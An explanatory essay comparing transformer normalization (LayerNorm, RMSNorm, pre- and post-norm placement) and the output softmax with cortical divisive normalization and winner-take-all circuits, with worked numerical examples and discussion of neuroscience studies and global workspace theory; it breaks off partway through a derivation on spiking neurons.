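# Layer normalization and the output softmax compared with divisive normalization and winner-take-all circuits in the brain

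## Layer normalization, the output softmax and the global workspace

Layer normalization and the softmax are two standard operations in transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models. Layer normalization divides a list of numbers inside the network by one measure of their overall size. The softmax turns the network's final scores into probabilities that add up to one. In both cases the numbers share a divisor, so each result depends on all the numbers.

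Layer normalization and the output softmax resemble operations that neuroscientists describe in the brain. In divisive normalization, many neurons in the cortex respond as if their input were divided by the activity of a surrounding group of cells. In a winner-take-all circuit, the most strongly driven cell suppresses the others. The resemblance matters for global workspace theory, an account of conscious access in which contents compete for a place in a store of limited capacity. If a transformer's normalization is equivalent to the brain's competition, language models have one ingredient of a workspace by design, but if it is closer to a simple rescaling, any competition inside them must have another cause.

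### One token through the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and from then on keeps one vector at each token position. This vector is the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, describes the stream as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. If the text so far is "The capital of France is", the stream at "is" initially encodes little more than the identity of that token.

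Two types of layer then alternate. An attention layer brings in information from earlier positions, so the vector above "is" can take up something about France. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time and passes the vector through a large bank of simple nonlinear units. Each layer reads the stream, computes a new vector and adds it to the stream. One attention layer and one MLP layer make a block, and large models stack dozens of blocks. DeepSeek V3 has 61, according to Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*. In the usual design, a layer can delete something from the stream only by adding a vector that cancels it.

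After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row produces a score for its token, called a logit. The softmax converts the logits into probabilities, and the program that runs the model draws a token from them, here very likely "Paris". The program adds that token to the text, the model embeds it, and the process repeats. The layers never receive the probabilities themselves, only the token drawn from them.

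Competition between single coordinates of the residual stream would be of limited interest, because content mostly does not sit in single coordinates. Interpretability researchers look for features. A feature is a direction in the residual stream that stands for some content, and the projection of the stream onto that direction gives its strength. On this picture the stream $h$ is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions,

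$$h \approx a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + a_3 f_3 + \dots$$

with most of the weights at zero at any given moment. Researchers have found features for matters as low-level as the part of speech of the current word or the length of a line in characters, and for matters as abstract as the Golden Gate Bridge or the awareness of being in an evaluation. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model has more features than its stream has dimensions. The directions then cannot all stand at right angles to one another, and a strong feature will show up faintly in the projections onto some of its neighbours, quite apart from any normalization.

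### LayerNorm, RMSNorm and softmax

For a vector $x$ with $n$ coordinates, LayerNorm computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta_i,\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_j x_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^2+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the coordinates and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. The model learns the gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$ in training, and they stay fixed afterwards. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. For example, the mean of $x = (9, -3, 5, 1, 3)$ is 3. Subtracting it leaves $(6, -6, 2, -2, 0)$, whose squares average 16, so $\sigma$ is 4. With all gains at 1, all biases at 0 and $\epsilon$ small enough to ignore, the output is $(1.5, -1.5, 0.5, -0.5, 0)$.

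RMSNorm leaves out the subtraction and divides by the root mean square:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i=\gamma_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j x_j^2+\epsilon}}.$$

The squares of the same five coordinates average 25, so RMSNorm divides each coordinate by 5, the square root of that average, and outputs $(1.8, -0.6, 1, 0.2, 0.6)$. Raschka explains that RMSNorm controls the magnitude of the activations but, unlike layer normalization, does not force them to centre on zero.

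Multiplying $x$ by ten changes neither output, apart from a small effect of $\epsilon$. Both operations discard the vector's length and keep its direction (for LayerNorm, the direction left after subtracting the mean). For example, a feature along $(0.6, 0, 0.8, 0, 0)$ has strength 9.4 in $x$ and 1.88 after RMSNorm, exactly a fifth. RMSNorm shrinks every other feature by the same factor. LayerNorm subtracts the mean before dividing, which leaves the example feature at 1.3.

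Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that an engineer can fold layer normalization's gain, bias and mean subtraction into the weights of the neighbouring layers without changing what the model computes. The division can't be folded in the same way because the divisor depends on the input. Any claim about competition in layer normalization therefore has to rest on the division.

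Most open language models since 2023 use RMSNorm. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) lists the LLaMA, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families as examples and traces the choice to Zhang and Sennrich's 2019 finding that centring noticeably increased computing time but did little to improve quality. GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019), which interpretability researchers still often study, uses the older LayerNorm.

The softmax turns logits $z$ into probabilities $p$:

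$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

$T$ is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. For three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives exponentials of 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At a temperature of 0.5 the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and at 2 they flatten to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The order of the tokens is the same each time. As the temperature approaches zero, the leading token's probability approaches one, but at any temperature above zero every token keeps some probability.

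The output softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves its output unchanged. Doubling every logit has the same effect as halving the temperature, so the softmax is sensitive to the overall scale of its input, which LayerNorm and RMSNorm remove. Attention layers have their own softmaxes, which divide a fixed total of attention among earlier positions. The output softmax is separate and acts once per token, after all the layers have finished.

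### Where the model divides

*Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives equations for the two classic placements of layer normalization. In post-norm, a layer $F$ adds its output to the stream $x$, and the model normalizes the sum, $\mathrm{LN}(x + F(x))$. In pre-norm, the layer takes a normalized copy of the stream as input and adds its output to the unnormalized stream, $x + F(\mathrm{LN}(x))$.

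The placement of layer normalization matters when describing it as competition between features. Post-norm divides the stored vector, so when a layer adds something large, everything already in the stream shrinks and stays smaller for all later layers. Pre-norm divides only the copy that each layer reads. A feature can be weak in that copy but remain at full strength in the stream, and the next layer's divisor is computed from the updated stream.

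The original transformer of 2017 used post-norm. GPT-2 made pre-norm popular because of its advantages in training. Raschka cites a 2020 study by Xiong and colleagues, which found that pre-norm gives better-behaved gradients at the start of training and works without a careful warm-up of the learning rate. According to *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026), post-norm limits the scale of the residual stream but can weaken the gradients, whereas pre-norm is easier to train but lets the stream grow without bound.

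*Peri-LN* (2025) directly compares three arrangements, with five training runs for each. At 3.2 billion parameters, the post-norm models averaged 46.5 on a set of benchmarks and the pre-norm models 56.7. The third arrangement, Peri-LN, normalizes both the input and the output of a layer, and averaged 58.6. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* states that post-norm can end slightly ahead of pre-norm with careful tuning. Both can be true if a training recipe shared by all three arrangements does not provide that tuning, but the ten-point gap helps explain why developers moved away from post-norm.

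| Arrangement | What the layer does to the stream | Is the stored stream normalized? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | $N(x + F(x))$ | Yes | The original transformer |
| Pre-norm | $x + F(N(x))$ | No | GPT-2, GPT-3, PaLM and most models since |
| Output norm inside the branch | $x + N(F(x))$ | No | OLMo 2 |
| Input and output norm (Peri-LN) | $x + N(F(N(x)))$ | No | Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Arcee Trinity Large |

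Current open models mostly use pre-norm or one of the last two variants in the table. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) writes out the double arrangement and adds a final RMSNorm before the step that produces the logits. Accounts of OLMo 2 differ. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) counts it with the models that normalize both input and output, while Raschka, who describes its design in more detail, says it normalizes only outputs. In either case, the stream itself is not divided. Full post-norm is now rare, though *Hierarchical Residuals* proposes bringing it back after whole groups of layers to reset the scale of the stream.

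As *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains, each layer's share of the growing residual stream shrinks with depth, which the team behind the Kimi models calls dilution. Their remedy is Attention Residuals, in which each layer receives a weighted sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, with weights from a softmax (*Depth Memory*, 2026). One layer's output can then gain weight only if others lose it, which is not true of a plain sum. The model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses a less resource-intensive version of the scheme, with layers in groups of eight. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) instead widens the residual stream into several parallel streams and mixes them with learned matrices whose rows and columns each sum to one. The residual stream is therefore still a single running sum in most transformers,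 but no longer in all of them.

### Divisive normalization, winner-take-all and the workspace

In divisive normalization, a neuron's response equals its input divided by the sum of a constant and the total activity of a group of neurons called the normalization pool. If the input is 20, the constant is 2 and the pool's activity is 8, the response is 2. If the pool's activity rises to 18, the response falls to 1, even though the neuron's own input has not changed. This suppression is graded, so more activity in the pool weakens the response but never brings it to zero. The equation that neuroscientists fit to recordings has further terms, but the shared divisor is the part relevant to a comparison with transformers.

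A winner-take-all circuit is a network whose units inhibit one another until only one stays active. This process needs time and feedback. A unit with a small lead suppresses the others, which then inhibit it less, so its lead grows until they fall silent. Even a close runner-up ends up silent, whereas the second token in the softmax example above kept a quarter of the probability.

Global workspace theory describes the brain as many specialized processors that work in parallel, largely in isolation and outside conscious access. A representation becomes consciously accessible when it wins a competition to enter the global workspace, a store of limited capacity that the other processors can all read. This wide availability is called broadcast. The neuronal version of the theory adds that entry happens by ignition, a late, self-amplifying jump in neural activity in which one interpretation of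 the input either takes over completely or fails to enter. When the evidence is right at the threshold, the outcomes across trials fall into two separate groups, with little in between. The theory has influential supporters and serious rivals, and computer simulations of workspace neurons have made its claims about inhibition more definite.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* argues that something comparable exists in Claude. Its method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to the residual stream at a given layer would alter the model's present and later logits, averaged over many texts. The study uses it to identify the J-space, a sparse set of activation patterns that the model is ready to put into words. About 25 of these patterns are active at a typical moment, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations.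 They behave like workspace contents in a band of middle layers, from roughly a third of the way through the model to shortly before the output.

### Two questions

Does dividing by a shared total, or passing scores through a softmax, make a model's contents compete, meaning that strengthening one weakens another and so affects what the model does next?

Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, describe LayerNorm as a form of z-scoring across units and liken it to normalization in biological circuits because both keep the inputs and outputs of neurons in a desirable range. A full equivalence would also require that dividing units by a common value amounts to mutual suppression. The clearest opposing view comes from Baroni and colleagues, who replaced the changing divisor in GPT-2 models with a constant, retrained the models briefly, and found only a small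 rise in prediction error. They conclude that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". They also observe that LayerNorm's divisor lets each component of a model affect almost every component downstream. Supporters of the equivalence would look for this kind of coupling, but whether it has a useful function is in dispute.

A global workspace needs competition among all the contents that might enter, ending in ignition, when one content gets in and its rivals are kept out. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* argues that language models have a functional workspace. It reports some competition for entry to the J-space but says it is unclear whether this mirrors ignition in the brain. It also cites work by Janiak and colleagues, who gradually changed a model's input from one case to another and found stable regions with sharp boundaries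 in the middle layers, a pattern the study describes as winner-take-all. A sceptic could point out that, as the paper also notes, a transformer has no recurrent loops within a forward pass and no obviously separate processors to compete. The paper does not identify the mechanism that puts a content into the J-space, so normalization is only one candidate.

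## The case that layer normalization is the cortex's divisive normalization

The case for equivalence starts with a model of the cat's primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. Earlier models treated a simple cell in V1 as a linear filter that adds up the light in its part of the visual field with positive and negative weights, then fires in proportion to the sum whenever the sum is positive. Real cells depart from this in several ways. For example, their gain falls at high contrast (Carandini, Heeger and Movshon, 1997, *Linearity and Normalization in Simple Cells of the Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*). Heeger (1992), in *Normalization of cell responses in cat striate cortex*, kept the linear filter and added mutual inhibition among the cells, which scales down each response according to the overall contrast of the image. The revised model explained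 a significantly larger share of the recordings.

Carandini and Heeger (2011) later extended the idea beyond V1. In *Normalization as a canonical neural computation*, they proposed that the brain repeats this operation across regions and senses and applies it to different problems. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* lists smell, hearing, touch, attention, working memory and decision-making among the domains where researchers have applied the model. It also compares the operation to normalizing the length of a vector, which is what RMSNorm does, up to a constant factor.

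*Unconditional stability of a recurrent neural circuit implementing divisive normalization* (Rawat, Heeger and Martiniani, 2024) treats layer normalization as a specific instance of divisive normalization. It also includes batch normalization, an older technique that scales each unit by its statistics over a batch of training examples. Of the two, layer normalization more closely resembles divisive normalization in the brain. *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures*, which models how people listen to one voice among several, uses layer normalization because its divisor depends on the current stimulus, as in sensory systems, whereas batch normalization's depends on the training data.

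### The normalization equation

In its usual form the model gives the response $R_i$ of neuron $i$ as

$$R_i = g\,\frac{D_i^{\,n}}{s^n+\sum_j w_{ij}\,D_j^{\,n}}.$$

The driving input $D_i$ is the output of the neuron's linear filter with negative values set to zero. The exponent $n$ makes the numerator grow faster than the input, so with $n=2$, doubling the input quadruples the numerator. The sum in the divisor runs over the normalization pool, which usually includes neuron $i$ itself, and the weight $w_{ij}$ sets how much neuron $j$ contributes to neuron $i$'s pool. The gain $g$ scales the response.

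The remaining term, $s$, is the semi-saturation constant. For a neuron alone in its own pool, with $n=2$ and with $g$, $s$ and the weight all equal to 1, inputs of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 10 produce responses of 0.01, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.99. The response reaches half its maximum when the input equals $s$. Well below that point, the divisor hardly changes, so the neuron behaves like a plain filter followed by squaring, while well above it the response flattens out.

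Suppose this neuron has an input of 3, so it responds at 0.9. If a second neuron in the pool then receives an input of 4, the divisor rises from 10 to 26 and the first neuron's response falls to 0.35. Neuroscientists are referring to this drop when they call normalization a kind of competition.

### RMSNorm as a special case

To compare the two operations, square the output of RMSNorm. With $N$ for the number of coordinates, since $n$ is now the exponent,

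$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i^2=\gamma_i^2\,\frac{x_i^2}{\epsilon+\sum_j \tfrac{1}{N}\,x_j^2}.$$

This is the normalization equation with an exponent of 2, a pool weight of $1/N$ for every coordinate, a squared constant $s^2$ equal to $\epsilon$, and a separate learned gain $\gamma_i^2$ for each unit. LayerNorm gives the same expression with $x_i-\mu$ in place of $x_i$, so it amounts to a subtraction followed by divisive normalization.

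Squaring removes the sign, and the coordinates of a residual stream can be negative. The circuit that Rawat and colleagues analyse takes care of this. It settles at

$$y_i=\frac{z_i}{\sqrt{s^2+\sum_j w_{ij}\,z_j^2}}$$

when the input gains are 1. Here $z_i$ is an input of either sign and $y_i$ is the cell's membrane potential relative to its firing threshold. With equal weights of $1/N$ this is RMSNorm itself, without any squaring and with a gain of 1. Firing rates cannot be negative, so in the model two neurons with opposite preferences share the job. One fires when $y_i$ is positive and the other when it is negative. Neighbouring cells in visual cortex do come in such pairs, and Rawat and colleagues hypothesize that the arrangement exists throughout the neocortex.

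RMSNorm also reproduces the drop in response. With gains of 1, it turns $(3, 0)$ into $(1.41, 0)$ and $(3, 4)$ into $(0.85, 1.13)$, so adding the second input reduces the first output. The square of that output falls to 36% of its earlier value, compared with 38% in the cortical example above. An experimenter who recorded from one coordinate without knowing what kind of network it belonged to would report suppression by a stimulus that doesn't drive the coordinate.

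If a transformer's content sits in features, the comparison can still hold even though RMSNorm pools over coordinates. RMSNorm weights the squared coordinates equally, and an equally weighted sum of squares is the same in any set of perpendicular axes. So if the features are perpendicular to one another and the gains are equal, each feature's squared strength obeys the same equation, with the other features in its pool. Superposition makes this approximate, because features then overlap.

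### What happens to the strength of the input

The weak point of the mapping is the constant. Take the equation with $n=2$, $s=1$ and pool weights of 1, and compare a strong input with one a tenth as large:

| Input | Normalization equation, $s=1$ | RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (0.35, 0.62) | (0.85, 1.13) |
| (0.3, 0.4) | (0.07, 0.13) | (0.85, 1.13) |

The cortical responses add up to 0.96 for the strong input and 0.20 for the weak one, so a later area can still distinguish the two. RMSNorm gives the same output for both because it keeps only the direction of the input.

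In practice, $\epsilon$ is too small to preserve much of this information. Eyono, Levenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Inhibitory normalization of error signals improves learning in neural circuits*, use $10^{-5}$ in their layer normalization. This corresponds to an $s$ of about 0.003, so $\epsilon$ would have a noticeable effect only if the coordinates shrank to roughly that size. The stored stream of a pre-norm transformer keeps its length, but the length matters only indirectly, because each new addition changes the direction of a long stream less than that of a short one.

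A defender of the equivalence could reply that a model might keep one extra coordinate fixed at 1, whatever the text. The two inputs would then be $(3, 4, 1)$ and $(0.3, 0.4, 1)$. Applying RMSNorm with a squared gain of 1/3 and squaring the first two outputs gives 0.35 and 0.62 for the strong input and 0.07 and 0.13 for the weak one, exactly the values in the cortical column of the table. The fixed coordinate adds a constant to the divisor, as $s$ does. The architecture allows a model to learn such a direction, but the equivalence then depends on the trained weights, and one would have to look for the constant direction in each model.

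### Suppression between overlaid patterns

The main evidence for the shared divisor in cortex is cross-orientation suppression. A V1 neuron tuned to vertical gratings responds less when an experimenter lays a horizontal grating over the vertical one, even though the horizontal grating has no effect on the neuron when shown alone. A linear filter can't produce this drop, because adding an input that has no effect alone wouldn't change its output. In the normalization equation, the horizontal grating leaves $D_i$ unchanged but drives other neurons in the pool, which increases the divisor.

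Busse, Wade and Carandini measured this effect in cat visual cortex in 2009 while varying the contrasts of both gratings. According to *Functional implications of orientation maps in primary visual cortex*, the responses to the two gratings summed when their contrasts were similar and followed a winner-take-all rule when one contrast was significantly higher. Bao and Tsao (2018), in *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas*, describe a similar V1 finding as a change from averaging to winner-take-all.

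The same equation produces both averaging and winner-take-all responses, with no switch between them. Measure contrast in per cent, let $n=2$ and $s=10$, and suppose that each grating drives its own group of neurons. A grating at 50% contrast produces a response of 0.96 alone. Two gratings at 50% produce 0.49 each, about half of what each produces alone, which is averaging. If one of them drops to 12%, the stronger grating's group responds at 0.91 and the weaker one's at 0.05, compared with 0.59 if the weaker grating were alone. An experimenter would call this winner-take-all, but the weaker grating's group still responds slightly, and no unit has silenced another through feedback. In these experiments, "winner-take-all" describes how the response to two stimuli relates to the responses to each, and doesn't imply a winner-take-all circuit.

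Division is also not the only explanation of the data. Busse and colleagues took their result as strong support for a normalization model. *Functional implications of orientation maps in primary visual cortex* fed the same contrasts into a model without a normalizing surround, in which much of the suppression arises in the thalamus, the relay between the eyes and the cortex. The thalamic part alone predicted summation at similar contrasts and greater suppression when one contrast was higher. Adding suppression among neighbouring cells that prefer the same orientation produced the full winner-take-all pattern. The normalization equation may therefore describe V1 well even if part of what it describes happens before V1. This matters mainly if the claim is that cortex and transformers share a mechanism, rather than that they compute similar functions.

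### Faces, objects and the make-up of the pool

Bao and Tsao tested the model at a higher level of the visual system. They recorded from single cells in a face patch, a small region of the temporal lobe where most cells respond to faces, in three monkeys, and from a body patch in two. In the main experiment the monkeys looked at a fixed point while pairs of pictures appeared for a quarter of a second. Each pair combined one of three faces with one of three objects, at five relative contrasts and in four spatial arrangements. The researchers also showed every picture alone, and then fitted a weight $w$ to each cell such that

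$$R_{\text{pair}} = w\,R_{\text{face}}+(1-w)\,R_{\text{object}}.$$

At a weight of 0.5, the cell averages the two, and at a weight of 1, it responds as if the object were absent.

When the face was on the side of the visual field opposite the recorded hemisphere, the side that hemisphere favours, the median weights for the five contrasts were between 0.84 and 0.96. The face dominated the response even when its contrast was low and the object's was high. When the researchers swapped the two pictures, the median weight rose with the face's relative contrast, from 0.21 through 0.46 to 0.78, much as with gratings in V1. When the pictures were one above the other, the face again dominated in nearly all conditions.

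Earlier studies of randomly chosen cells in the same part of the brain had mostly found averaging. Bao and Tsao attribute the difference to which cells are in the normalization pool. In a face patch, the neighbouring cells also respond to faces, so an object that barely drives them adds very little to the divisor, and the response to the pair stays close to the response to the face alone. In a mixed neighbourhood, the object drives many cells in the pool and pulls the response down. On this account, the face can dominate the response without face cells suppressing the object's representation. The weights also did not change significantly over the first 400 milliseconds, whereas slow competition between the two representations should make the weight grow with time.

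This is the most serious mismatch with RMSNorm apart from the constant. RMSNorm has a single pool that weights every coordinate at a token position equally. This pool corresponds to the mixed neighbourhood, but RMSNorm has no counterpart to a face patch, where similar cells normalize each other and other content has almost no effect.

### Tuned and untuned pools in V1

For a long time, models of V1 also gave equal weight to all nearby neurons with overlapping receptive fields (the parts of the visual field to which the cells respond), whatever orientation each neuron preferred. This untuned normalization pool is the cortical pool most similar to RMSNorm's.

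Burg, Cadena and colleagues (2021), in *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex*, learned the normalization weights from data. They used recordings from 166 V1 neurons in two awake monkeys that viewed a sequence of natural images and textures, each shown for 60 milliseconds. Their model passes an image through 32 filters, divides each filter's output by a weighted sum of all 32 outputs, and combines the results to predict each neuron's spike count. They fitted the filters, exponents, constants and normalization weights together. They allowed only positive weights in the final step, so any suppression had to come from the division.

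Without the division, the model explained 46.6% of the variance that any model could explain. Adding one divisive stage raised this to 49.6%, which closed 52% of the gap to a larger, three-layer convolutional network that explained 52.3%. The learned pools were tuned, in that filters for oriented patterns were normalized mostly by filters with similar orientations. A version restricted to an untuned pool closed 41% of the gap.

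The statistical test clearly separates these two models, but tuning adds only about 0.6 percentage points of explained variance, out of a total gap of less than six. A model with equal weights therefore captures most of the benefit of division in this dataset. This slightly strengthens the case for equivalence, because RMSNorm would be a poor model of V1 if predicting the responses required tuned pools.

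Human brain imaging also supports the tuned pool. Bloem and Ling (2019), in *Normalization governs attentional modulation within human visual cortex*, showed six observers pairs of overlaid striped noise patterns whose orientations were either the same or perpendicular. The response to a pair was always smaller than the sum of the responses to its parts, as normalization predicts, and the shortfall was larger when the orientations matched. This difference was clearest in V1 and weaker in the next two areas. Given the same images, a standard model of V1 with an untuned divisor predicted no difference between the two types of pair, but adding a tuned component produced one. The sample was small, but the effect appeared in most of the individual measurement points within V1.

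Stimuli outside a neuron's receptive field also influence its response, and both pools seem to be involved. Henry, Jazayeri and colleagues (2020), in *Distinct spatiotemporal mechanisms underlie extra-classical receptive field modulation in macaque V1 microcircuits*, kept 106 macaque neurons firing with a steady grating and flashed other gratings around it, with a new orientation every 20 milliseconds. They found suppression that didn't depend on the surrounding orientation in 55% of the neurons, and suppression tuned to it in 79%. The untuned suppression peaked after 55 milliseconds on average, and the tuned suppression, which came from farther away, after 76 milliseconds. A quarter of the neurons showed an early boost from surrounding gratings aligned with their own. A divisor that only grows with activity can't produce a boost, so the normalization equation leaves out part of how neighbouring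 neurons affect one another.

### How widely the equation holds

Doostani, Hossein-Zadeh and colleagues (2023), in *The normalization model predicts responses in the human visual cortex during object-based attention*, compared the equation with two simpler rules, a weighted sum and a weighted average. Nineteen people viewed semi-transparent pictures of bodies and houses, alone or superimposed, and attended to one of the pictures or to a coloured dot. The researchers fitted each model on half of the imaging data and tested it on the other half, so that extra parameters gave no model an unfair advantage. Normalization predicted the responses better than either rule in all five visual areas examined. Its predictions were close to those of a plain average when people weren't attending to the objects, and the two models differed more when people attended to one of the pictures. In the equation,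 attention multiplies the attended stimulus's term in both the numerator and the divisor, which increases that stimulus's contribution to the response and reduces the other's.

*A Normalization Circuit Underlying Coding of Spatial Attention* reports a similar effect in the primate lateral prefrontal cortex, where 232 of 236 tuned units responded to four simultaneous stimuli with less than the sum of their responses to each one alone, and mostly with close to the average of those responses. Zayyad, Maunsell and MacLean (2023), in *Normalization in mouse primary visual cortex*, found that neurons in mice also normalize, and that the strength varies between neurons about as much as it does in cats and macaques. RMSNorm lacks this variation because it divides every coordinate by the same number and treats coordinates differently only through gains that don't depend on the input.

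However, these averages can mislead. *Neurons in Primate Visual Cortex Alternate between Responses to Multiple Stimuli* examined spike timing in a motion area of the monkey's visual cortex while two stimuli lay inside a cell's receptive field. Most cells were better described as responding mainly to one stimulus at a time than as responding steadily to a mixture. A firing rate averaged over such episodes looks exactly like the output of a shared divisor. If the finding holds more widely, some of the evidence for graded division is evidence for rapid alternation instead, and a single pass through RMSNorm has nothing resembling that alternation.

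### How a circuit could divide

Neurons receive excitation and inhibition, and it isn't obvious how they could divide one number by another. Inhibitory interneurons, cells that connect locally and suppress their neighbours, are the leading candidates for performing the division. Eyono and colleagues cite Atallah and colleagues (2012), who manipulated one class of interneuron in mouse V1 and saw largely divisive and partly additive changes in the main excitatory cells. Eyono and colleagues also cite a circuit in the fly's olfactory system, where local interneurons scale down incoming odour signals before they reach the next cells.

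Rawat and colleagues analyse a circuit in which division emerges from feedback. Each excitatory cell, with potential $y_i$, has an inhibitory partner with potential $a_i$. The excitatory cell re-excites itself, which amplifies its input, and the inhibitory cell turns this amplification down. In the simplest version, with input gains of 1,

$$\tau_y\,\dot y_i=-\sqrt{a_i}\;y_i+z_i,\qquad \tau_a\,\dot a_i=-a_i+s^2+\sum_j w_{ij}\,y_j^2\,a_j.$$

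The dots stand for rates of change, and $\tau_y$ and $\tau_a$ set how fast the cells react. In the left-hand equation, the input $z_i$ raises the excitatory cell's activity, while a decay that strengthens as $a_i$ grows pulls it back towards zero. In the right-hand equation, activity across the pool drives the inhibitory cell.

Once the circuit has settled, both rates of change are zero. The left-hand equation then gives $y_i=z_i/\sqrt{a_i}$, so $y_j^2a_j$ equals $z_j^2$, and the right-hand equation becomes $a_i=s^2+\sum_j w_{ij}z_j^2$. Substituting this back gives the normalization equation in its signed form. With inputs 3 and 4, $s=1$ and weights of 1, the inhibitory cells settle at 26 and the excitatory cells at 0.59 and 0.78. The squares of the excitatory values, which the model treats as firing rates, are 0.35 and 0.62, as in the table above. Each excitatory cell settles at the quotient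 because its decay balances its input there, so no cell has to perform a division.

The circuit reaches this state gradually, and faster for strong inputs. The decay rate is proportional to $\sqrt{a_i}$, which is 5.1 for the inputs 3 and 4 and 1.1 for inputs a tenth as large. Recordings show a similar dependence on contrast. Heeger (1993) derived from the normalization model that cells should fire a burst when a stimulus first appears, before normalization has built up, and that the burst should be shorter at higher contrast. RMSNorm has no such phase because it computes the divisor and applies it in one step.

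Rawat and colleagues prove that the simplest version of the circuit is locally stable for any number of neurons, any parameters and any input, so it returns to its resting state after a small disturbance. When the connections among the excitatory cells are arbitrary, they prove stability only for the smallest circuit, though simulations suggest that larger ones are stable too, and the circuit follows the normalization equation only approximately. The simplest version has exactly one resting state for each input, so two equal inputs produce two equal responses, rather than one response winning as in a winner-take-all circuit.

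Because the circuit is stable, the researchers could train it with the standard method for recurrent networks, without the usual techniques for preventing unstable training. It beat other biologically motivated models at classifying images and performed about as well as LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, on sequences. Developers similarly use layer normalization in transformers to keep training stable.

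### Does inhibitory normalization help a network learn?

If cortex and transformers normalize in the same way, normalization by inhibitory cells should bring the same benefits as layer normalization. Eyono and colleagues tested this by training artificial networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory units to recognize clothing in small images whose brightness they shifted at random. Ordinary layer normalization improved accuracy, and it helped more when the shifts were larger.

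The researchers then removed layer normalization and trained the inhibitory units to normalize the excitatory activity instead. One group of inhibitory units subtracted from this activity and another divided it. Both groups learned from a local objective, which was to bring the excitatory units' mean activity to zero and their mean square to one, while the excitatory connections learned the classification task. The inhibitory units successfully normalized the activity. They used only activity from the previous layer, so they had to predict the correct divisor before the excitatory units responded.

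Yet the inhibitory networks still did worse than those with layer normalization. Activity was similar in the two types of network, but their connections changed differently during training. Layer normalization also alters the error signals that travel backwards through a network and determine how each connection changes. It rescales these errors, subtracts their mean and removes the part that lines up with the unit's current activity. When Eyono and colleagues applied the same three operations to the errors in the inhibitory networks, accuracy rose to the level of layer normalization. Subtracting the mean was enough by itself at both brightness ranges they tested, but neither of the other two operations was.

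This result partly supports the equivalence, since inhibitory units can learn the forward computation. But it also shows that the benefit comes from normalizing the error signals used in learning, and nobody yet knows whether cortex does this. Baroni and colleagues found that GPT-2 models lose little when a constant replaces the changing divisor, which is also consistent with layer normalization mattering more for training a network than for running it.

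The experiment may be less informative about current language models than it seems. A brightness shift adds the same amount to every pixel, so a task built on such shifts favours operations that subtract a mean. RMSNorm, which most open language models released since 2023 use, doesn't subtract the mean from activations in the forward pass or from errors in the backward pass. These models therefore lack the one component that proved sufficient in the experiment's networks, yet they train well.

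### Term by term

Layer normalization most closely resembles divisive normalization when the input is strong enough that $s$ hardly matters, the pool is untuned, and the response has had time to settle after the stimulus appears.

| Term | Cortex | RMSNorm | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent $n$ | Varies between models. Burg and colleagues learn it from recordings, and Rawat and colleagues' circuit uses 2 | Always 2, for the squared output | Yes, as a special case |
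| Constant $s$ | Large enough to affect responses, so that weak and strong inputs remain distinguishable | About 0.003 with $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, too small to matter for ordinary inputs | No, unless the model holds some direction of the stream constant |
| Pool weights $w_{ij}$ | Part untuned, part weighted towards neurons with similar preferences | $1/N$ for every coordinate at the same token position | With the untuned part only |
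| Sign of activity | Firing rates are never negative; pairs of neurons with opposite preferences can represent both signs | Coordinates take either sign | Yes, if one coordinate corresponds to a pair of neurons |
| Time course | Builds up after the stimulus appears; suppression from the surround peaks at about 55 ms (untuned) and 76 ms (tuned) | A single step | With the settled response only |

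## The case that the output softmax is a winner-take-all circuit

The softmax divides by a shared total, as RMSNorm does, but it exponentiates each score first. This exponential replaces the power $D_i^{\,n}$ in the normalization equation, and the softmax has no constant $s$. The exponential turns differences between logits into ratios between probabilities, so at a temperature of 1, a token whose logit is 3 higher than another's gets about 20 times its probability, whatever the two logits are. Some models of spiking neurons contain the same exponential, and in those models the softmax follows from a few assumptions about inhibition.

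### Neurons that share one inhibitory signal

In *Bayesian Computation Emerges in Generic Cortical Microcircuits through Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity*, Nessler, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2013) modelled a group of excitatory neurons that all receive the same inhibition. Excitatory input raises the membrane potential of neuron $k$ by $u_k$, and the shared inhibition lowers it by $I$. The neuron fires at random times, at a rate that grows exponentially with its potential, $r_k=e^{u_k-I}$. According to Nessler and colleagues, this exponential rule agrees well with most experimental data.

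Suppose that one of the neurons has just fired. The probability that it was neuron $k$ is that neuron's share of the total rate:

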